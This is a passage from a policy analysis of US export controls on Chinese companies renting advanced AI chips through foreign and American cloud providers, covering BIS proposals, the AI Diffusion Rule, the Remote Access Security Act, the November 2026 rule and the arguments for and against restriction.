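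Each provider would have needed a written "customer identification program". The provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. If the customer was foreign, the provider would check these details against documents or other evidence until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The program would have to state when the provider would refuse or close an account it could not verify. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify their programs to Commerce every year.

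Providers would also have had to identify a customer's "beneficial owners", defined as individuals who held at least 25 percent of it or exercised "substantial control". The headquarters test for chip buyers instead depends on where the ultimate parent company is based. A Singapore subsidiary of a large listed Chinese company might have no individual owner with 25 percent. The provider would then have had to decide who exercised substantial control, a term BIS was still asking for advice on.

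A provider could avoid the identity checks by persuading Commerce that it had a good enough program for detecting and deterring abuse. It would still have to report AI training.

The reporting duty applied when a provider knew that a deal with a foreign person "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could aid cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in the EAR. The provider had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft.

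BIS did not say how large a model had to be. It planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Under the interim threshold in Biden's order, training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and run in a single data center on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic.

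If BIS had adopted those figures, it would have received very few reports about Chinese companies. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

Under the proposal, Commerce could have blocked customers only through two "special measures." One would have let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for everyone in a particular country, and the other would have applied to particular foreigners. The Secretary would first have had to find that the country had a significant number of people who obtained or resold American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that the foreigner had a pattern of doing so. The proposal defined this activity as attempts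 to compromise computer systems or the information on them, so training a commercial chatbot on restricted chips would not have qualified.

Commerce could nevertheless have shut out every customer in China, including AI developers that had done nothing wrong, if the Secretary had found enough hackers there using American clouds. The measure could also have covered accounts that others held on these customers' behalf, which might have included accounts held by some Singapore subsidiaries. It would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The notice is inconsistent about when the measure would begin. The start is 30 days after publication in the explanatory part, but the draft regulation gives providers at least 180 days.

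The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a lease as large as Tencent's $7 billion deal with Oracle, the penalty could in theory have reached $14 billion. Willful violations carried fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Three leases under the proposed rule

Suppose an American hyperscaler had wanted to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia to an AI developer in Shanghai. Under the proposal, it would have had to verify the developer and its owners, and could then have gone ahead. It might also have had to report the developer's training, depending on the threshold, which the proposal did not set. At 40 percent of peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs, the cluster would have taken more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and it would have been too small to meet the interim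 definition anyway. Commerce could have ended the rental only with a special measure.

The result could change if the same hyperscaler provided the chips in Johor. If its Malaysian subsidiary owned the servers and signed the lease, the proposal would not have applied, because the subsidiary was not a US person and the servers were neither American-owned nor in the United States. If the American parent owned the servers, they would have counted as American infrastructure, and Commerce could have treated the subsidiary as a foreign reseller. A hyperscaler could thus have reduced its obligations by transferring the servers to a foreign subsidiary. Oracle's leases to ByteDance and Tencent would have raised the question of which Oracle company owned the servers.

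In the second case, a Singapore company opens an account with an American cloud provider and rents the capacity to a start-up in Beijing. The provider would have had to make sure the reseller ran its own identification program, and give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request. The reseller would have verified the start-up's identity and told the provider about any reportable training within 15 days. The provider would have passed the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller neglected these duties and did not correct the problem, the provider would have had to stop dealing with it within 30 days. The rule would have identified the start-up if the reseller was honest and competent, but it would not have stopped the rental.

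The third case is an Indonesian operator that owns its Nvidia servers, as Indosat did when it rented chips to INF Tech. The proposal would not have covered that lease, because Indosat was not a US person, its servers were in Jakarta, and it was not reselling an American company's cloud. Nvidia and Aivres were American, but they sold hardware rather than computing time. A special measure would not have reached Indosat either, since it would have bound only American providers.

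The same reasoning applies to Megaspeed in Singapore, Nscale in Britain and Tencent's provider in Japan. Oracle was the only named operator in the large deals that was clearly an American cloud company.

### The objections of 2024

BIS received nearly 500 comments, Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Many came from industry groups, and cost was one of their main complaints. BIS estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. The range was wide partly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies.

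The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, compared BIS's estimate, which it put at $39, with a survey of banks, whose customer reviews cost $500 to $4,500 each and took 31 to 210 days. The coalition also argued that a provider could not identify its foreign customers without checking every customer, including Americans.

These costs matter for a web host with thousands of small accounts, but are trivial for a lease on a large AI cluster. Even the most expensive bank review would cost less than 0.05 percent of the $100 million that Indosat spent on hardware for INF Tech. Heim and Egan made the related argument for controls that providers could direct them at the heaviest users of computing power. CSET (2024) suggested that BIS begin with customer identification alone and refine the requirements with providers to keep costs down.

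Industry's most serious objection was that the identity checks would not work. The technology trade association CCIA and ten other groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that hackers would give false information (CCIA, 2024). They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. The groups wanted Commerce to rely on the abuse-deterrence programs that the proposal offered as an exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology also saw potential in that route, if Commerce specified what such a program needed to contain (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024).

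Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defended the general approach in ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024). He argued that the hardware a customer rents and the hours it runs already reveal a lot. A customer with 20,000 linked H100s is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". This is a good answer for large AI clusters, but the committee had studied hackers, who need only a cheap server for a few days and can then abandon it.

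Privacy groups worried about the data providers would have to hold. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) warned of breaches, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) objected to how much user information companies would collect and disclose. CCIA and its co-signatories feared trouble with the European Union, whose data-transfer agreement with the United States depends on American privacy protections. They also asked whether the reports would conflict with a US law that restricts what cloud companies may disclose about customers without legal process.

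BIS had tried to limit the problem by leaving national identification numbers out of its draft and restricting who could see the records. Fist thought the AI reports raised another problem, because a French laboratory might not want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to track what it was training. He suggested hardware that could verify facts about a computation without revealing the code or data. That might protect trade secrets, but it would not protect the stored names and payment details.

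Supporters largely agreed with critics that the proposal was vague. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the definition of IaaS covered any service on which customers could run software that was "not predefined", which might include a blogging platform. The US-China Business Council said providers could not know whether a transaction "could result" in a large AI model. Friedman reports that BSA, a software industry group, wanted a more narrowly targeted rule. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended a threshold based on computing power, which BIS would adjust over time, and Fist wanted BIS to clarify whether the figures in Biden's order applied. A numerical threshold would have made the duty workable, but the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations would have been too high to cover a model like DeepSeek's V3.

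The trade groups also predicted that customers would leave American clouds for foreign ones. CSET suggested that BIS address this by persuading allied governments to adopt similar requirements. Fist conceded that foreign clouds could often replace American ones, and thought that in such cases it might be better to keep customers where the United States could observe them. The third lease above supports the trade groups' prediction, because a Chinese developer could have moved from an American cloud to an Indonesian one, rented the same Nvidia chips, and avoided both the identity check and the report.

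Microsoft took a middle position. It wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and collect only the most useful information, according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

### Shell companies and split workloads

Fist acknowledged that anyone who could pay for a frontier training run could also afford shell companies, forged documents and disguised internet addresses. Tan raised the same problem and added that a developer can spread its work over several data centers so that no single provider sees how much computing it uses in total.

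A provider has a fair chance of identifying an ordinary subsidiary, because large leases run for years and involve deposits, credit checks and engineers who need support. Spring and Apex signed contracts under names unlike those of ByteDance and Alibaba, but the connections were not hard to establish. A deliberate front is harder to detect. If five nominees each held 20 percent, all of them would fall below the proposal's ownership threshold, and the provider would have to find out who controlled them. It would also have a commercial reason not to investigate thoroughly. The proposal treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but BIS would have had to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

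Splitting a single training run among distant data centers is possible but inefficient. Developers can have the sites exchange results less often, but this sacrifices some speed or quality. Giving different jobs to different providers is easier, with the initial training in one place and later training or experiments in another. The proposal did not require providers to compare customers, so each would have reported only the training it knew about. The interim threshold made this weakness worse because it applied only to clusters in a single data center.

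Shell companies and split workloads are most effective together. A provider can add up the chips that one customer rents under several accounts, but not if each account appears to belong to a different company. Tan proposes stricter checks on companies connected to the Entity List, and audits once a customer's use passes a certain level. That would concentrate the checks and audits on a few large customers, but it would still depend on linking each customer's accounts correctly.

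BIS would also have needed staff to check the providers' work. It estimated the government's cost at $409,200, based on reviewing about 500 notifications. That might pay for reading the notifications, but probably not for tracing the owners of offshore companies. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that controls on hardware were already straining BIS's resources.

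### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. CCIA and its co-signatories had asked Commerce to put the AI training reports in a separate rule so that it could rework them, but the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. After that, no order required Commerce to write a rule on the reports, or explicitly required it to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

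Trump's 2021 order remained in force. A notice from the White House (2025) lists it among the measures against cyberattacks and mentions only the revocation of Biden's order. Commerce could therefore still have required American providers to identify their foreign customers, and the draft regulation cites the 2021 order among its legal authorities but not Biden's 2023 order.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy of the rule from March 2025. In May 2026, Tan still called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel" and said providers would have to check their customers if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS wrote rules under it.

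## Attempts to restrict remote access from 2025 to November 2026

The January 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers was still not final in January 2025, when BIS returned to controlling the chips themselves. Its new rule required a license or a license exception to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and set conditions on what some buyers could rent out. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, and no general restriction on renting to Chinese companies took effect until November 2026.

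### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in President Biden's last week in office. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. The new rule also covered large clusters in other countries, because BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models required one.

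The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, could generally receive chips in those countries without a license. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other embargoed countries. Operators in all other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, could buy a small number of chips each year without a license, apply for a license within a national cap, or have BIS vet them in advance as a "validated end user".

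BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure it had used for chips since 2023. The rough conversions below are based on an H100's TPP of about 15,800.

| How the operator obtained chips | Limit on quantity | Express limit on renting them out |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for allied companies in allied countries | None | No training of controlled models for companies based or located outside the allied group |
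| Exception for small quantities | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) | None |
| Ordinary license outside the allied group | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | None, though BIS could add conditions to a license |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | No training of controlled models for companies based outside the allied group |
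| Universal validated end user, open only to companies from the allied group | 25 percent of the company's AI computing power outside allied countries, and 7 percent in any one of them | No training of controlled models for companies based outside the allied group |

### How far the rule reached rented chips

Accounts differ on whether the rule would have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Its text restricted rentals only for training models whose weights the rule had placed under export control. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private. BIS also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone released a better open model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to match.

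An operator using the exception for allied countries had to certify that it would not rent out chips to train a controlled model for a company from outside those countries, unless BIS gave permission. Nscale would have had to sign this certificate before installing the chips it rented to ByteDance in Norway. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP in total (about 16,000 H100s). ByteDance's cluster was well below that threshold.

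Validated end users accepted the same restriction. In countries outside the allied group, they needed permission to train a controlled model for anyone, even an American company. But they could rent chips to Chinese companies for inference. BIS wrote that it would prohibit such rentals only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

These limits would have affected mainly the largest leases. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta would need more than 16 months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance and Aolani planned for Malaysia could reach it in about a month. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took about one-thirtieth of the threshold, would have been legal on either cluster.

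In the same rule, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights, so a controlled model trained in Johor on controlled chips would have been subject to the EAR. A tenant would have needed a license to send the weights to China, again with a presumption of denial, regardless of how the operator had obtained its chips. BIS also told cloud providers that trained controlled models for companies outside the allied group to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and warned that a provider that ignored the risk might be aiding a violation.

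A developer could avoid the control on weights by publishing them. The rule did not specify how an operator should treat a model still in training that its developer had only promised to publish, although the conditions for validated end users expressly did not prevent intentional publication.

The rule would not have banned leasing to Chinese companies, but its caps might have restricted them by limiting the supply of chips. The planned ByteDance cluster totals about 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice Malaysia's whole allocation for ordinary licenses. Aolani, the operator, would probably have had to become a national validated end user, which would have required it to list its current and potential customers in its application and report its customers to BIS twice a year. BIS would then have known about the lease before the chips arrived and could have refused the application.

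### The withdrawal and the May 2025 guidance

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* says BIS also told its officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* says the instruction came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS.

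Industry and US allies had protested against the rule, Morrison Foerster wrote in 2026. The country list helps explain the protests, since it put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the same capped group as Malaysia. The limits on renting to Chinese companies seem to have contributed little to the rule's failure, but they were dropped with the rest of it.

The same day, BIS issued its two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as an update to earlier advisory opinions. The statement described three activities that might require a license when they helped to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country: supplying chips to a cloud provider that would use them for this training, an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already had, and any support from a US person.

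All three applied only if the company knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. When Aivres sold racks to Indosat for INF Tech, which denies doing military research, the statement would have required a license only if Aivres knew of such a use.

That is hard to know about a general-purpose model. The same model can run a shopping assistant and summarize intercepted messages, and its developer may not have chosen its customers when training begins. BIS partly addressed this with its broad definition of knowledge and told companies not to blind themselves to the facts. Companion guidance that day advised extra scrutiny of data centers above a certain size. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* told American manufacturers to expect future enforcement cases based on awareness of a high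 probability. But BIS did not presume that every Chinese developer worked for the military.

BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military purposes, even if they had broken no rule. Being listed could cut off a neocloud's supply of Nvidia chips and leave it with little to sell, so the threat could have worried operators more than the license requirement did.

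Chinese companies continued to rent restricted chips abroad after the statement. Tencent signed its lease in Japan seven months later, and ByteDance's plans with Aolani became public soon after that. Both are consistent with reading the statement as leaving ordinary commercial training legal.

The statement mattered for the later argument about BIS's powers. By listing chips already in a provider's possession, BIS suggested that a new use of installed hardware might count as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moved it.

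### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been working on a law that would let BIS control remote access itself. The House passed its first *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) on September 9, 2024, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation, records no further progress. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

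Sponsors introduced a new version of the *Remote Access Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2025. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item subject to the EAR from another location "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service".

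This definition would cover a developer in Shanghai who logs in to a cluster in Johor, and also one who logs in to a cluster in Virginia, because it does not depend on the chips being exported. It applies to any foreign person, so BIS could in principle use it against customers in France as well as China. It also covers controlled items other than chips. Baker McKenzie mentions software as a service, which BIS had placed outside the EAR in its 2014 opinion.

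The bill would let BIS restrict leases but would not itself prohibit any. BIS could bring enforcement cases against American and foreign companies that broke its restrictions, and could exempt allies, small customers or inference. Supporters could therefore vote for the bill without agreeing on which rentals to ban, which may help explain how easily it passed the House.

On January 12, 2026, Representative Mike Lawler asked the House to pass the bill under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This procedure limits debate and floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

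The Senate again referred the bill to its Banking Committee and did not vote on it before BIS acted in November. The Lobby gives no reason for the delay. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Lawyers disagreed about whether BIS needed the Act. Some argued that BIS could not regulate a service under existing law, because the Export Control Reform Act authorizes it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. BIS had said since 2009 that a provider of computing time did none of these things. The House had now voted twice to add remote access to that law, which suggested that the law did not already cover it.

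The bill doesn't necessarily mean that BIS lacked authority over remote access, because legislators often confirm a power that an agency may already have, to protect it from challenge or push the agency into using it. Baker McKenzie wrote that the bill would "expressly expand" BIS's authority, and "expressly" leaves open the possibility that BIS already had some implied authority.

Other lawyers, including Tan at Carnegie, thought that BIS could attach conditions to the chips without regulating the rental itself. The buyer's planned use was already one factor in BIS's decisions on whether a chip could be shipped, and the Diffusion Rule had required buyers to promise not to rent out chips for certain training. Even under the 2009 opinion, a condition on exported computers could restrict their remote users.

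The two approaches can lead to different results when, for example, an American supplier sells a rack to a Malaysian operator, which rents it to a developer in Shanghai.

A control on the rental regulates the act of giving the developer access. The operator needs permission before the developer logs in, regardless of what the supplier knew or when the rack arrived. The control can also apply when the developer rents a rack in Virginia that was never exported. But BIS needs legal authority over services, and must apply it to a Malaysian company serving a Chinese one.

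An end-use control on the chips regulates their shipment. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the operator will use the rack to serve the Shanghai developer. BIS clearly has the power to require one because the rack is subject to the EAR and remains so in Malaysia. But if the supplier honestly expects the operator to serve Malaysian banks, it can ship the rack without a license under this control. The control also doesn't cover a rack that an American company buys for use in Virginia, since nobody exports it.

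The rules are harder to apply when an operator starts with Malaysian banks as customers and takes on a Shanghai developer two years later. Although nothing new is shipped, BIS could still claim that an in-country transfer had occurred because the end use or end user had changed. But if every new cloud customer counted as a new end user, a busy provider would make thousands of transfers a day, and the 2009 opinion would have little effect.

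BIS could avoid this by treating the operator as the end user throughout. The operator would then need a license because its own use of the rack had changed, from running a data center for local banks to running one for a Chinese AI company. The customer would still receive only a service. The argument is coherent, but it requires a broad reading of "transfer", since the rack keeps the same owner, stays in the same room and may run much the same software.

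BIS therefore had a strong case for its authority over new shipments, but its authority over chips already installed was more open to challenge. That authority did little to address rentals inside the United States, where the Act would have added most. BIS later chose the end-use approach, and Morrison Foerster reports that the resulting rule applies to changes of use after the original export, even by someone who was not a party to that export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

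The end-use approach also had the practical advantage that BIS could put a rule into effect without first proposing it and taking comments, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that usual duty. BIS had used the exemption for the Diffusion Rule, but the 2024 proposal on cloud customers had gone out for public comment.

### The last months before the rule

BIS was slow to use whatever authority it had. In early 2026 it reportedly considered another rule on chip exports but withdrew it, leaving the Diffusion Rule without its promised replacement. In August, press reports said BIS was reviewing Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and a draft rule followed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics.

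Nvidia also reportedly set its data center partners a quota, requiring non-Chinese customers to make up at least 51 percent of the total. This was a commercial condition that Nvidia could enforce by withholding chips, so it needed no new law. A partner could still have rented almost half its capacity to Chinese companies. The quota's effect would have depended on whether Nvidia applied it to each cluster or to a partner's whole business. If it applied to each cluster, it would have ruled out deals like INF Tech's in Jakarta, where one Chinese tenant was the reason for the purchase. If it applied to the whole business, a large telecommunications company could have met it easily, but a neocloud like Nscale, which depended on ByteDance for most of its 2025 revenue, could not.

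Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity before restrictions could prevent it. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, reportedly approached European providers. Renting in Europe would have avoided a restriction limited to shipments to Southeast Asia, but it offered less protection against a control based on where the customer was headquartered. A reservation would also be of little use if the operator could not get a license to honor it.

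BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff, wrote the final text and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The announcement does not explain the arrangement. It came while the Megaspeed affair was drawing attention to chip diversion, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

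The interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if they know the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, or just over four GB200 racks. INF Tech's cluster is nearly eight times that size. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company, so BIS can now attach conditions to sales that previously needed no license.

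## The arguments for restricting remote access and for leaving it open

Members of both parties in Congress wanted to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and some American AI developers and researchers favored tighter controls in general. Nvidia and much of the cloud industry wanted to keep most of that access open. The countries that hosted the data centers stood to lose business, and Beijing opposed any restriction.

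### Renting and buying

In the U.S. House debate on the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, supporters mostly argued that the existing rules were inconsistent. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, said export controls were "only as strong as the weakest link". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, also supported the bill but blamed President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

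The bill would only let BIS act, but the House Select Committee on China wanted Congress to direct BIS to require a license for cloud access to controlled chips and to treat such access as "functionally equivalent to an export". The committee also wanted to cover Chinese companies that use advanced American models over the internet without renting chips.

Nvidia replied that the gap was deliberate. When ByteDance's plans in Malaysia became public, a spokesperson told reporters that "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", according to Tom's Hardware. The spokesperson added that winning those clouds' business would bring "tens of billions of dollars" and well-paid jobs to the United States. The 2023 rule supports Nvidia's claim that the gap was deliberate, since BIS addressed Chinese cloud providers but not their customers. But that shows only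 what BIS chose in 2023, when rentals were much smaller.

A company that owns a chip in Shanghai can use it for its whole working life, even if relations with Washington break down, and can move it to a military laboratory. Renting a chip in Johor gives a company only the results of its computations. Tan thinks that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical chips, but that the cloud is more than enough for training frontier models and analyzing intelligence. The inconsistency of restricting chip exports while allowing remote access is therefore greatest for training, which was a main purpose of the large leases.

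Washington could also make its rules consistent by allowing Chinese companies to buy the chips. It took a step in that direction in January 2026, when it began considering licenses for the H200. So comparing renting with buying can't by itself justify a restriction, and supporters also had to show that Chinese companies' use of the chips was harmful.

### Military uses

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that foreign users might, for example, rent chips for surveillance with spyware or biometric identification, for training models that help with weapons of mass destruction, or for offensive hacking. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, claimed more broadly that China's AI buildup "fuels its military" in the committee's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

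Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. He adds that the Pentagon uses the same chips in automated targeting projects. This suggests a possible military risk, but the entities that sought access may not have obtained it, and many state-linked institutions do no military work. The largest known renters are consumer internet companies.

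BIS could already act against some military uses under its May 2025 statement, if a company knew of them. A Chinese military institute would also have good reason to keep secret data off a foreign company's servers.

But the model doesn't stay on those servers. A commercial developer can train a general-purpose model in Malaysia on public data and bring it home, and a military institute can then adapt it with secret data on chips in China. The operator in Malaysia would see only ordinary commercial training, so a control limited to known military use wouldn't stop it. A broad control would, but it would also block much harmless work.

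Baumgartner also told the House that the bill concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text before the House covered any "foreign person" if the Secretary of Commerce found that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of the bill, and its breadth helps explain why.

### Competition between AI companies

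Supporters of restriction also wanted to protect American AI developers. As Tan describes their argument, American companies have spent billions of dollars on frontier models, and Chinese companies that rent the same chips may match those models sooner and more cheaply, then take customers around the world. The Select Committee argued that each H200 sold to China uses supplies that American companies need, because memory is scarce and factories can package only so many advanced chips. The same reasoning applies to a chip that an operator in Johor buys for a Chinese tenant.

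Nvidia sees the same customers as an asset. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in November 2025 that America had to "win the support of every developer", including developers in China, according to S&P Global (2025). Developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rework it to run on another company's chips. Chinese engineers therefore have a reason to keep using CUDA for as long as they rent Nvidia chips.

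The Select Committee's own findings partly support Nvidia. The committee says that most Chinese AI companies still depend on CUDA, while a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer incompatible alternatives. Tang and Tran nevertheless doubt that selling H200s will keep China dependent, because Beijing's push for domestic chips hasn't slowed. Chinese regulators have reportedly tied some imports to minimum purchases of domestic chips. Chips rented abroad don't pass through Chinese customs, so renting may keep companies using CUDA a little longer. But companies that train on Nvidia chips and serve users on Chinese ones already have to maintain software for both.

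A newer argument for restriction concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the argument to Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls. They think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power before such systems arrive. Some also want American developers to slow down for safety, which they think the country can risk only if China slows down too.

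The other camp includes Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. Its members expect recursive self-improvement to be another step in normal AI development, and think tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance. If the first camp is right about the timing, delaying Chinese developers by six months could matter a great deal, even if they later caught up. If progress is more gradual, the delay matters much less and Nvidia's long-term position in China matters more.

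### Bargaining power and retaliation

Tan sets out an argument that closing the rental market would give Washington more bargaining power by making its chip export licenses more valuable. A company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less need for the H200s that Washington might license, so Washington can ask for less in return for a license. The Remote Access Security Act might help even if BIS never used it, because the US could threaten a restriction in negotiations.

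The argument against restricting remote access is that China can retaliate. It answered the September 2025 extension of the Entity List with broad export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. US tariffs also contributed to that decision. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American defense companies rely on them. The two governments later suspended their measures under a one-year truce.

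The dispute over rare earths is better evidence that export controls risk retaliation than that they are useful in bargaining. Supporters of controls can say that the United States obtained rare earths by giving up a control, but the control was new, and the United States mostly regained access it had before the dispute.

China has also retaliated on a smaller scale. On June 22, 2026, it imposed export controls on ten American companies, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) describes this as a reply to a Pentagon blacklist. China also restricted government purchases from 46 companies, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). Beijing therefore has options between a written protest and a general cutoff of rare earths, and a new US control may not provoke a cutoff, the most damaging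 response.

The day after BIS announced the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering with normal trade, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said it wanted to resolve the matter through consultation but would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way".

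Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" to mean applying American law to conduct abroad. The complaint has some merit, because the rule can determine whether a Malaysian company may serve a Chinese one in Malaysia. The United States answers that the operator wants chips made with US technology, and that Washington may set conditions on supplying them.

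Beijing seems to have objected because it wanted to decide for itself how quickly Chinese companies give up Nvidia, rather than have Washington decide. It did not want them to buy as many American chips as possible, and had itself discouraged them from using the H20, citing security concerns.

The timing made retaliation a more immediate concern. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the trade truce ends on January 10, 2027, and expects the future of the controls to depend on talks before then. The 90-day deadline for data centers falls more than a month after the truce ends, so the two governments could still change the policy before most operators had to cut off any customers.

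### What US agencies might learn

Tan also argues that American agencies might learn about Chinese AI from Chinese companies' use of US cloud services. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. The providers generally say that they do not monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means to. Even without reading customers' data, a provider can tell when a customer starts using thousands of chips and how long it uses them.

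This benefit was smallest where most of the known rentals took place, because few providers there were American, though Oracle's leases are an important exception. A Chinese developer that expects surveillance can also keep its most sensitive work on chips at home.

A ban would remove whatever visibility exists, though, and a developer that moved to a data center in China would be harder to observe. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence is worth more than the computing power China gains. Only people with access to classified information could judge how much American agencies have learned this way.

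### Whether Washington could cut off access in time

Opponents of a ban said rented chips were safer than sold ones because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, a point Heim and Egan had made to BIS.

But the provider controls the customer's access. If the provider is Malaysian, the US government can try to persuade it to act, or punish it by restricting future chip supplies, but cannot cut the customer off directly. Nvidia may not be able to either. Tang and Tran report that its new software can show which country some chips are in but does not let the company disable them. A provider whose main customer is Chinese also has a strong reason to delay, since cutting off that customer could bankrupt it.

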